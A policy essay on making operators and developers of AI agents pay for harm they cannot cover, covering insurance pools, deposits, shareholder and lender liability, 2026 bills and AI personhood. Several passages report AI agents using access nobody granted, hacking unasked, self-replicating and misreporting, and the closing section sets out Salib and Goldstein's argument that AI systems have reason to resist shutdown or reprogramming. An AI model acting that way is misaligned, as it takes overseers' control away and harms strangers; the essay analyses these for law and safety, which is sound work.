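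The pool is cheap to run because it collects most of this money only after an accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of private cover. That is about 0.2% of the maximum payout, whereas insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% for catastrophic AI risks.

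Billing members afterwards works only if they can pay. Under the federal rules in the eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, each owner must therefore prove every year that it could pay its share. It can use a surety bond, a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow, or financial statements that show enough cash. If an owner still doesn't pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a claim on all its property and suspend its licence.

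Victims may have to wait, though, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. No accident has yet required these payments. Insurers paid about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the private cover then available, and advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes.

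Trout argued for copying this approach in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic AI accidents, up to a limit, and require them to carry insurance. He expects insurers of such rare disasters to study how they might happen, monitor their customers and lobby for stricter safety rules. He later proposed a mutual owned by the developers, in which every company would lose money when a rival is careless, an unusual feature of the nuclear pool.

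An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. If six developers each paid the nuclear amount, they would raise less than $1 billion. To match the nuclear pool's $15 billion, each would have to promise $2.5 billion. Anthropic could easily pay that, but Cohere almost certainly couldn't.

Small operators would gain even less from a pool. If ten companies like the invoicing company shared every loss equally, each would bear only $1 million of a $10 million accident it caused, and at that level it would spend nothing on care. Nuclear owners also pay only a small share of a catastrophe they cause, but the NRC licenses and inspects their plants. If the same fault caused accidents at 1,000 operators with $2 million each, they would have $2 billion to pay for $10 billion of harm, so their victims would get 20 cents on the dollar, the same as without a pool.

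### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson object that its liability cap lets the industry avoid the cost of its worst accidents. The 2011 accident at three Fukushima reactors has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that US owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $42 billion or more. Supporters reply that the scheme guarantees money that victims might get slowly, or not at all, from ordinary lawsuits. Reactor owners must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

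Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on what the company could have paid without the cap. For a company with $1 billion, a $16 billion cap changes almost nothing, and the pool gives victims money they would not otherwise get. For a company with more than $100 billion, the same cap removes liability it could have paid, which makes it judgment-proof by law. In the 1950s, there may have been no nuclear industry without a cap. The largest AI companies have raised enormous sums without one, so the case for giving them a cap looks weak. A legislature could require the pool and leave its members fully liable for any damages above it.

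### Deposits for AI agents

Weil and colleagues suggest that the scale of AI risks might lead policymakers to require developers and providers to buy insurance or "otherwise demonstrate the ability to pay". An operator could do the latter by posting collateral, held in escrow by a bank or payment company. The escrow holder would pay victims after a court ruling or settlement and return the money if nobody made a claim within a set time.

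A deposit for each agent would correct the incentive to run too many. In the earlier example, a shared fault has a 5% chance each year of costing strangers $2,000 per agent. If the company had to deposit $2,000 per agent, each extra agent would add $100 a year to its expected losses, the same as the expected harm to strangers. But if the money could have earned 5% more elsewhere, the deposit would cost the company another $100 a year per agent, doubling the total. A bond would tie up less money, if a surety would write one.

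How long the deposit is held also matters. Services Australia learned of the Medicare portal breach 84 days after it began. If the operator had been able to withdraw its deposit 30 days after it shut the agent down, the money would have been gone before the victim knew of any loss.

### How much should the operator put up?

The nuclear rules are one model for setting the amount. Small reactors must carry cover of $185 per kilowatt of heat output, multiplied by up to two if many people live nearby, with a minimum of $4.5 million and a maximum of $74 million. This formula is crude, but the amount rises with the harm an accident could do.

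A regulator could set the required amount for an agent that sends payments by multiplying the most it can send in a day by the number of days a mistake could go unnoticed. If the invoicing company's agents could send $200,000 a day and an employee checked the accounts every five days, the requirement would be $1 million. The company could halve it by halving the daily limit.

A formula like this would reward the precautions that judgment-proof operators neglect. At 2% a year, a $10 million deposit would cost the company $200,000 annually. Installing the $40,000 system for reversing mistaken payments would reduce the required deposit to $1.5 million and its annual cost to $30,000. The company would therefore install the system, even though liability alone gave it no reason to.

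General-purpose agents are much harder to assess. An agent that can browse the internet and run code might book flights one day and rewrite a database the next, and there is no obvious limit to the harm it could cause in an accident. Its permissions can also be a poor guide to that harm, since the agent in the Medicare breach used access that nobody had given it. A regulator would probably have to sort agents into broad classes, with a high minimum for those that can run code on the open internet and no minimum for those that only draft text.

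It could also exempt agents that can hurt only the operator's own customers. Shavell argues that financial requirements tend to do more harm than good in that case, because customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous service.

### Do these rules protect large companies?

A $5 million requirement is two and a half times what the two founders have, but less than 0.01% of the cash that Anthropic held in the summer of 2026. Large companies could support such a rule because it would keep out competitors. Customers would then pay higher prices, and more of the work would go to a few operators whose agents might all share the same fault.

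Part of the advantage that small companies would lose is unfair. The company with $2 million can charge $160,944 a year less than a company with $10 million for the same service and make the same profit, but only because it takes less care and leaves strangers with unpaid losses. In Texas, many of the small producers that left under the guarantee rule had poor environmental records.

The objection is stronger for a small company that would be careful but can't raise the money. Letting it choose between capital, insurance and a bond helps, because a surety or insurer that has inspected its agents can vouch for it at a fraction of the cost of $5 million in capital. Basing the amount on what the agents can do also helps. California's flat $5 million is a heavy burden for a company testing one car but trivial for one with a large fleet.

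Lighter rules for small operators are a worse answer if their agents are just as dangerous. The nuclear scheme exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from the industry pool and limits their liability to $560 million, with the federal government paying whatever their insurance doesn't cover up to that limit. But a small reactor contains less radioactive material than a large one, whereas two people with $2 million can rent the same model as a bank and give it access to the same accounts. If a legislature wants to help small operators compete, it could pay part of their bond fee, which would leave strangers fully protected and show the cost in the budget.

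## Who besides the operator could be made to pay?

Insurance, capital rules and bonds make an operator arrange, before an accident, to pay for the harm. The law could also let victims collect afterwards from somebody else, such as the operator's owners, lenders or managers, or the developer of its model. By Shavell's test, making another party liable reduces risk to the degree that this party has assets at stake and can control what the operator does.

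If the law made a wealthy third party pay the $8 million that the invoicing company can't, a 5% chance of an accident would cost the third party $400,000 a year on average. It would charge the company at least that much more for the loan, model or whatever else it supplied. The company would then offer its service only if the benefit exceeded $569,315, the service's cost to society. If the third party could also insist on payment limits and human approvals, it would demand the efficient $230,259 of care, because its own average loss would fall to $80,000. A wealthy third party can therefore correct the decision to deploy even if it has no control over the company's precautions, but it needs that control to correct the level of care.

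### Owners

Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts despite limited liability, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. In the United States, victims usually have to show that the owners treated the company as an extension of themselves, for instance by mixing its money with their own, or used it to commit fraud. Giving the company too little capital counts against the owners but is rarely enough by itself.

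Che and Spier cite the best-known example, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), in which a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The owner had split the fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, and each cab carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. The court refused to make the owner pay merely because the company had so little. The judges thought the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low.

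Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) found that US courts had pierced the veil, holding shareholders liable for the company's debts, in about 40% of roughly 1,600 reported cases, but never when the company's shares were publicly traded. Courts pierced the veil less often for accident victims than for people who had a contract with the company, even though the latter could have protected themselves in advance.

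The founders of the invoicing company could avoid most of this risk by keeping separate accounts and proper records, which would not make their agents any safer. A parent company that works through a subsidiary is more exposed to liability if its own staff write the agents' instructions and set their permissions. Even after *Bestfoods*, a parent that ran a polluting plant itself was liable for its own conduct, and a court might apply the same reasoning to a parent that runs its subsidiary's agents.

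Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman go much further in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), proposing that shareholders pay whatever accident damages a company can't, each in proportion to their holding. Suppose a venture capital fund owns 40% of the invoicing company and the two founders own 30% each. If an accident causes $10 million in damages and the company can pay only $2 million, the fund owes $3.2 million and each founder owes $2.4 million. If the founders have only $1 million each, the victims collect $7.2 million in total. The fund doesn't have to make up what the founders can't pay, so investors don't need to investigate one another's wealth before they buy shares.

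The rule would also cover public companies. If a company worth $2 trillion did $200 billion more harm than it could pay for, someone who had held $10,000 of its shares would owe $1,000. Hansmann and Kraakman expect share prices to reflect the risk of such bills, which would give managers a reason to reduce that risk.

Critics replied that much of the money would be impossible to collect. Janet Cooper Alexander pointed out that state courts often have no jurisdiction over shareholders who live elsewhere. Joseph Grundfest argued that capital markets would defeat the rule, because investors whose assets courts couldn't reach would end up holding the shares of dangerous companies, while others bought securities that tracked the shares without carrying the liability. Both objections are much weaker for a start-up with three shareholders than for a company with a million.

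Che and Spier argue that outside shareholders who expect to pay for accidents want a larger share of the company in return, which leaves the founder with less to lose. If the outsiders are passive, as most are, the company may become more dangerous. But Che and Spier think the founder would take more care if victims could collect from the founder's own savings.

Their taxi example shows both effects. The entrepreneur needs $300 for a medallion, will earn $200, and can cut the chance of a $1,000 accident from 20% to 10% through effort that costs the equivalent of $18. Suppose the entrepreneur raises the $300 by selling shares, and every shareholder owes a proportional part of any unpaid damages. Investors who expect a careful driver will want 75% of the shares. In an accident, the entrepreneur would then lose a quarter of the $500 business and owe a quarter of the $500 shortfall, a total of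 $250. Cutting the risk is therefore worth $25 to the entrepreneur, more than the $18 cost, so the entrepreneur makes the effort. An entrepreneur with no savings has only $125 to lose and doesn't make the effort.

If the invoicing company's two founders own all of it and each have $1 million in savings that victims can collect, shareholder liability doubles the company's spending on care. Pledging those savings to a surety would have the same effect.

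### Lenders

According to Che and Spier, the economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995 that making lenders liable can lead borrowers to take less care. The lender charges more interest to cover the risk, and the higher interest reduces the profit that the borrower would lose in an accident. Lender liability can have this effect even though a bank has money and can attach conditions to a loan, and so seems to pass Shavell's test.

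The table applies four rules to the taxi loan. It assumes that the lender can't observe the entrepreneur's effort but correctly predicts it.

| Rule | Amount borrowed | Interest | What the entrepreneur loses in an accident | Careful? | Victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender always paid first | $500 | 0% | $0 | No | $0 |
| Lender paid first up to $300 | $300 | 0% | $200 | Yes | $200 |
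| Victims paid first | $300 | 25% | $125 | No | $500 |
| Lender pays victims' shortfall | $300 | 67% | $0 | No | $1,000 |

When the lender must pay the shortfall, interest takes the entire profit, so the entrepreneur has no reason to buy the taxi. That is a loss to society, because a careful taxi earns $200 and costs only $118 in effort and average harm.

Che and Spier recommend a Limited Seniority Rule, under which debt ranks ahead of victims' claims up to the amount the business needs to get started, and any further debt ranks behind them. Of the rules they compare, this one leads to the most care, but victims recover less than they would if they ranked ahead of every lender. Courts don't need to set the limit exactly, because a limit that is somewhat too low still works better than ranking all debt behind victims.

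The limit could be very low for most operators of AI agents, since they rent their models and servers and need to buy little equipment. A bank that lent the invoicing company money against three years of subscriptions would then rank behind the victims for almost the whole loan. That would remove most of the benefit of borrowing to shield assets, with little harm to honest operators.

Making lenders liable is more attractive if they can see what the borrower does. Che and Spier find that a lender that can accurately monitor the borrower's care should owe all the damages the borrower can't pay, because it will then write a loan contract that rewards efficient care. Banks probably can't monitor the operators of AI agents this well yet, since even insurers gather little data on how their customers use AI.

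Pitchford and, separately, Boyer and Laffont proposed a compromise in which the lender pays part of the shortfall. Lender liability may also affect how much firms borrow. Ulph and Valentini (2004), cited by Che and Spier, found that firms took on more bank debt as their environmental liability rose, but that the increase was smaller where banks could be liable too.

### Developers

A developer that hosts its own model has more control than a bank has. It can turn away high-risk customers, require a person to approve payments, watch for signs of trouble and cut off every agent at once. The largest developers also have far more money than the operators they supply.

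Developers are often the only ones who can repair a fault that many operators share. Suppose a fault in a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm at each of 1,000 operators, and each operator has $2 million. The harm averages $100 million a year, and the developer could prevent it for $50 million a year. Liability gives the operators little reason to pay for the repair, because it would save them only $20 million a year in total. If the developer had to cover what the operators couldn't, the repair would save the developer $80 million a year, so it would fix the fault.

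The operator, however, chooses the task and the permissions. A developer might notice that an agent is sending payments, but it may not know that the invoicing company has removed its daily limit, or that the employee who approves payments never reads them. Developers might respond to liability by charging every operator the same extra fee, so careful operators would subsidize careless ones.

Victims might also sue the developer simply because it is rich. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of Manus, an agent from the Chinese start-up Monica AI that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone had used Manus to cause harm, Ball writes, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit, regardless of its role in the harm.

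Adding a rich co-defendant can lead the operator to take less care. If victims could collect the full $10 million from the developer, and the developer couldn't recover anything from the invoicing company, the company's own $2 million would be safe. It would stop spending on care, and the chance of an accident would rise from 5% to 10%. A legislature can prevent this by making the developer pay only what victims cannot collect from the operator. The company would still risk losing its $2 million, and the developer would have a reason to demand further precautions in its contract with the company.

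None of this works well for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor them, cut them off or charge them for the risk, and they can remove its safeguards. The developer can only test the model more thoroughly before release or decide not to release it. Ball expects any liability rule to amount to strict liability for these developers, since a closed model always allows more robust precautions. Some of them, such as Mistral, might also be unable to pay for a large accident, in which case neither the operator nor the developer could fully compensate victims.

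### Punitive damages for near misses

No developer could pay for the worst catastrophes, no matter how the law divided liability. Weil proposes charging for that risk earlier, through punitive damages after a smaller accident that revealed the same danger.

Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but a developer with $200 billion expects to pay only $20 million a year. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a near miss that does $10 million of damage. If a court awarded $10 billion after every near miss, the developer would pay an average of $1 billion a year, the same as the average harm from the catastrophe. The developer could afford the award, so the threat of liability would be credible.

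The court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and an error in that estimate would change the award proportionally. US courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award in this example would be 1,000 times the compensation.

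Che and Spier are sceptical of inflated damages in general. Only companies that are still solvent pay the extra money, and they tend to be solvent after minor accidents, which society should prefer to major ones. A developer might install a switch that stopped a runaway agent after $10 million of damage, preventing a possible catastrophe. If the developer then owed $10 billion, the law would have punished it for a safeguard that worked. Courts would need to reduce the award when a developer's own precautions had contained the damage.

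Punitive damages also do nothing further to deter a company that already stands to lose everything, and Che and Spier add that larger awards give solvent companies more reason to shield their assets.

### Managers

Shavell suggests criminal liability as one way to deter people who would take too little care if they could lose only their assets, because managers fear prison even if their company is worthless.

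Suppose the invoicing company's founders dreaded prison as much as losing $8 million. If every accident led to a conviction, they would have the equivalent of $10 million at stake and would take efficient care. If only one accident in ten led to a conviction, the threat of prison would add the equivalent of $800,000 to what they had at stake, and the company would spend about $103,000 on care. The chance of an accident would then be about 3.6%, compared with 5% without criminal liability.

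Convictions are likely to be rare because most serious crimes require intent or recklessness, and an agent may do something that nobody at the company wanted or expected. Some laws don't require intent, though. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem. He was fined $250. Prison terms on the same basis would be much harder to justify, since they would punish people who had tried to run their agents safely.

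Managers can also owe damages personally for wrongs that they commit or direct. Limited liability wouldn't protect the founders if they told their agents to debit strangers' accounts. But holding managers liable adds only their savings to what victims can collect, and larger companies commonly promise to cover their managers' legal costs and buy insurance for them.

Shavell points out that criminal penalties are costly for society to impose. They also bring victims no money, and founders could evade them by appointing a manager who knows little about the agents. They are probably most useful against people who conceal accidents or strip a company of its assets, because that conduct is deliberate and leaves evidence.

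### US proposals in 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports doubts that existing law makes them liable. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Weil worries that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law would hold nobody responsible. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also found no clear answer in existing rules.

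Employers normally pay for harm that their employees cause at work, but only if the employee committed a legal wrong, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so a victim must show that a person or company was at fault or rely on a law that doesn't require fault.

In November, officials from the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, urged federal agencies to limit "regulatory liability" for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, calls this a turnaround, because a month earlier the same task force had threatened companies that reported late. The advice concerns action by regulators, so victims could presumably still sue. More reports might help them find out who had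 harmed them, but the advice does nothing for victims of an operator that has no money.

Congress is considering several bills that would change who is liable. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act after a hearing on 30 September. The bill would make both operators and developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

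葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that, under the bill, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. Both federal prosecutors and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to jail.

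The bill would help victims of a penniless operator only if the developer had failed to take reasonable precautions. Otherwise, they could sue only the operator. The bill also covers only hacking, so it might not apply if the invoicing company's agents sent money to the wrong people using access that a customer had given them.

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released as a discussion draft on 7 October (Targeted News Service), comes closer to solving the judgment-proof problem. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would be easier for third parties to sue them. Strangers harmed by the invoicing company's agents could then sue a developer with billions of dollars without having to show that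 it had done anything wrong. Strict liability wouldn't help them if the developer also lacked the money to pay.

Durbin and Hawley's earlier bill, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, would let a victim hold the deployer, which includes the operator of an agent, liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then seek the money back from the developer. If the developer of the invoicing company's agent went bankrupt, this clause would give victims access to the company's $2 million. A clause making developers liable in place of insolvent operators would usually be worth much more. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

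Another discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It too could give victims a solvent defendant if a developer had breached its duty, but imposing a duty of care on an operator does not give it the money to pay damages.

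### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. The maker of a defective component is liable too, and a victim can collect the full amount from either company. If the invoicing company sold its agents as a product, and a defect in the underlying model caused the harm, victims could collect from the model's developer.

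The directive can therefore help victims when a manufacturer lacks the assets to pay, but only for some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses such as money taken from an account, and businesses can't claim at all. Most of the invoicing company's victims would get nothing. The directive covers companies that make or supply products, so an operator that only uses an agent to provide a service may fall outside it.

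One provision lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when victims can't collect because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states don't have to set up such a scheme.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew, would have covered negligence claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. These rules would have helped victims win cases, but not collect from a defendant without money. Without the directive, negligence claims depend on each member state's law.

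### Safety regulation

A regulator can require precautions before an accident, when even a thinly capitalised operator has something to lose. Suppose the law required the invoicing company to take the efficient $230,259 of care. Complying would cost it $80,944 a year more than its present policy, net of the lower damages it would expect to pay. If inspectors visited one operator in five each year and fined careless ones $500,000, complying would be cheaper for the company. It could pay that fine out of its $2 million, but it could not pay one imposed after a $10 million accident.

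Shavell identifies two limits to this approach. A regulator has to know which precautions to require, which is difficult when agents and their uses change every few months. And an operator that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm its activity is still likely to cause. If it took the required care, the invoicing company would deploy for any benefit above $250,259, even though its service would cost society $330,259. An annual fee of $80,000, the average loss that strangers would still bear, would make up the difference.

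Current proposals for safety regulation mostly concern the largest developers. The draft Great American AI Act would make large frontier developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Courts could penalise companies and order them to comply. An order to stop work would also be effective against an operator without money, but the bill doesn't cover small operators.

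Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit behind the idea of licensed private verifiers, argues against relying primarily on lawsuits to govern frontier developers. His main argument is that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, because people can misuse such a technology in too many ways for its supplier to be responsible for all of them. Liability also tends to depend on whether harm was foreseeable, and Ball suspects that a company selling something as general as intelligence could foresee any human wrong.

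He also has practical objections. Judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, case by case, and one bad ruling could set back the US industry in its competition with China. Awards for similar injuries vary widely. Only about half of what US defendants pay in such lawsuits reaches victims, whereas the federal scheme for vaccine injuries delivers about 85%.

Ball would instead let developers opt in to certification by licensed private bodies that set safety standards and audit compliance every year. A certified developer would be immune from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He accepts that businesses and individuals should be liable for harm they cause when they use AI, and that a developer should be liable if its model escapes during testing and defrauds people.

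Ball's comparison with the telephone fits deliberate misuse better than accidents. The man who wanted a place in a fitness class didn't ask his agent to hack the booking system. When an agent does something harmful that its operator never requested, a closer comparison may be a fire started by a badly maintained power line, which Ball agrees the electricity company should pay for.

Ball's proposed immunity would make the judgment-proof problem worse, even for deliberate misuse. Someone harmed by a user with $2 million in assets could no longer claim against the developer, and certifying the developer would not increase the user's assets. A legislature that adopted his scheme would have more reason to require insurance or a bond from anyone who gives an agent dangerous permissions.

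## Would making an AI system a legal person help?

A legal person is an entity that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. People and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI systems as property under current law, with no rights or duties and therefore no liability of their own. It would keep that status and trace responsibility to the humans involved. If the invoicing company's agents debit strangers' accounts, the strangers can sue the company, and perhaps its founders or the model's developer, but not the agents.

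Some scholars and legislators have suggested making AI systems legal persons, for different reasons. Some want to create a fund of money that victims can claim. Others want AI systems to own property so that they have something to lose when they do harm. Others think that AI systems may one day be conscious and deserve rights for their own sake, but that question doesn't affect whether operators take care or victims get paid.

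### An electronic person with its own fund

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) contains the best-known proposal for a fund. It asked the European Commission to consider "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", according to Out-Law News' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*. The most sophisticated robots would become "electronic persons" and have to make good any damage they caused. The Parliament also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance and a compensation fund that would limit the liability of manufacturers, owners and users who paid into it.

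Under Roman law, a master could let a slave manage a sum of money called a *peculium*, and people who traded with the slave could generally claim no more than that sum from the master. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) cites a description of the *peculium* as a "proto-limited liability company", but expresses doubt that long-discarded laws of slavery are the best argument for AI personhood.

More than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter in 2018 against the European Parliament's idea of electronic personhood, and an expert group that advised the Commission on liability rejected it in 2019. The group thought that people or existing companies could be held liable for nearly all the harm that autonomous systems might do. An electronic person could compensate victims only if it had assets of its own, and those assets would in effect cap what victims could collect. Victims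 would then try to recover the rest from the people behind the machine, as they already do with companies. The Parliament dropped the idea in October 2020, in the resolution that called for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI.

The invoicing company illustrates the group's point about the cap. Suppose the law turned its agents into an electronic person with $50,000, and the company owed nothing more. The company could then lose only $50,000 in an accident, so it would have the same incentives as a parent that runs its agents through a subsidiary with $50,000. The table shows how this would affect the version of the company that has $10 million and could pay for the whole accident itself.

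| Who pays for the accident | Care | Chance of accident | Victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $230,259 | 1% | $10m |
| Electronic person with $50,000 | $0 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Electronic person that must hold $5m | $160,944 | 2% | $5m |
| Electronic person with $10m of insurance, insurer sees care | $230,259 | 1% | $10m |

Compulsory capital or insurance undoes most of the cap's damage. But even with a $5 million requirement, the company is less careful than it was without the electronic person, because its other $5 million is no longer at risk. Full insurance from an insurer that can observe care only brings the company back to where it started.

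The two-founder company with $2 million would become more careful if its electronic person had to hold $5 million and the company could raise the money. A law requiring the company itself to hold $5 million would have the same effect.

A separate fund has some practical advantages. Victims would know whom to sue, even if they couldn't tell whether the operator, the developer or a customer was at fault. The operator's bank couldn't take the money ahead of them, because the fund would belong to a different entity. But other measures would also help victims in these ways, without limiting what the operator owes. A public register of operators would give victims a defendant, a deposit in escrow would keep the money away from lenders, and strict liability would spare victims from proving fault.

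### Agents without an owner

Personhood might help more when nobody can find the agent's operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares such agents to ships. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and hear a claim against it, so victims have a defendant even when the owner is out of reach. By the same logic, the law could make an ownerless agent a legal person that courts can sanction.

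*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) interprets the ship cases differently. The US Supreme Court decided *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* in 1828, but nobody thought the casks were legally responsible for anything. Such cases let a court take control of property when its owner is absent or unknown. A court could presumably do the same with an ownerless agent's server or cryptocurrency without making the agent a legal person.

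On either view, victims get only what the court can seize. Seizing a ship can compensate them because it may be worth tens of millions of dollars, but a copy of an open-weight model is worth nothing because anyone can download another. A legislature could require every agent to have a fund for compensating victims, but someone who releases an agent anonymously is unlikely to pay into it.

The court would also need to know which agent owned which fund. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person in 2030 who lets an AI model speed up their home internet connection. The model starts 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and every remaining AI system reports that it stayed within its instructions.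 It isn't clear whether the original model and its copies are one agent or 18.

If each agent had its own fund, the contractor would have to prove which agent caused the harm before claiming any money. An operator could exploit this by giving the riskiest work to a copy with almost no money in its fund. Treating the whole group as one legal person would prevent that, but someone would still have to decide which agents belonged to it.

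### The accountability objection

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They warned that people could use AI persons to shield themselves from the consequences of their own conduct, and that there would be no effective way to hold an AI person to account if it violated other people's rights. A court can't imprison software, and a plaintiff who wins a lawsuit against it can't collect damages if it has no money.

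A legal person's creditors can go unpaid even when its backers are very rich. A group of governments, including those of Britain, West Germany and Japan, set up the International Tin Council to stabilise the price of tin. In 1985 the council ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Four years later, Britain's highest court ruled that the council was a separate legal person and its creditors couldn't collect from the member governments. The governments eventually paid part of the debt in a settlement.

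Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, applies the objection to AI companies. Companies earn money and hold assets, which makes them worth suing, but AI doesn't hold or generate assets independently. If personhood shielded developers, victims could sue only the AI. Requiring the AI to carry capital, insurance or a bond might not be enough, because nobody yet knows how much harm AI can do, and the developer would certainly have more money than had been set aside. Shielded developers would probably take more risks and release products without proper vetting.

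Supporters of personhood can reply that an AI person doesn't have to replace human defendants. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold an AI person's human owners responsible for harm the owners could reasonably have prevented. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) likewise argues that any personhood law should keep human-run companies responsible.

That reply answers most of the objection, but it makes the fund less useful. If the operator is liable and has $10 million, victims don't need an AI person with $50,000. If the operator has only $2 million, the AI person helps victims by whatever amount the law requires someone to put into its fund, and a bond for that amount would help them just as much.

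Alexander and colleagues think people debating AI personhood often confuse two kinds of legal person. A company is a fictional person, which the law creates to organise relations among people. A human being is a non-fictional person with a legal identity, which the law recognises but doesn't create. Legal identity brings basic rights such as the right to life and freedom from slavery.

The accountability objection mainly concerns fictional persons, because the people who set one up decide how much money it has. Legal identity wouldn't ensure that an AI system could pay damages either. A human with full legal rights and $20,000 in collectable assets is judgment-proof for most serious accidents, and an AI system in the same position would be too. Alexander and colleagues accept that courts may be able to handle today's liability cases while treating AI as property. They are more worried about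 future systems so autonomous and humanlike that the law can't treat them as objects without contradicting itself.

### The case for property and contract rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) instead want AI systems to have rights in order to reduce the risk of violent conflict between people and AI systems that are at least as capable as people.

1. Companies will build AI systems that can carry out long-term plans in the world, and by default some of the systems' goals will conflict with people's.
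2. The law treats such a system as property, so its owner can switch it off or reprogram it. The owner has a strong reason to, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is much less valuable than a replacement that shares 80%.
3. Either step would stop the system from achieving its present goals, so it has a reason to resist. Each side then does best by disabling the other, even though both would be better off at peace.
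4. Imposing legal duties on the system doesn't change this, because a system that already expects its owner to switch it off has little more to lose.
5. A right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough either. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful, and it would help the system only at people's expense.
6. Contract rights would let both sides gain by trading. People might supply computing power, for instance, in return for a cure for a cancer. Property rights would let the system keep what it received, and the right to sue would protect it from theft.
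7. Many small trades would eventually be worth more than defeating the other side, so both would have a reason to keep the peace.

The claim about legal duties is the judgment-proof problem applied to the AI system itself. A penalty would deter a system that expects to lose everything anyway no more than it would deter a company that is already bankrupt.

An example with invented numbers shows what trade is supposed to change. The figures are what each outcome is worth to each side.

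| | Both peaceful | Only one attacks | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 3 each | Attacker 4, victim 0 | 1 each |
| With trade worth 2 to each side | 5 each | Attacker 4, victim 0 | 1 each |

Without trade, attacking is better whatever the other side does. It earns 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against an attacker. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With trade, staying peaceful earns 5 against a peaceful opponent, so neither side gains by attacking first. But attacking is still the better response to an attack. Trade therefore makes peace possible in this example but doesn't guarantee it, because peace still depends on each side expecting the other to be peaceful.

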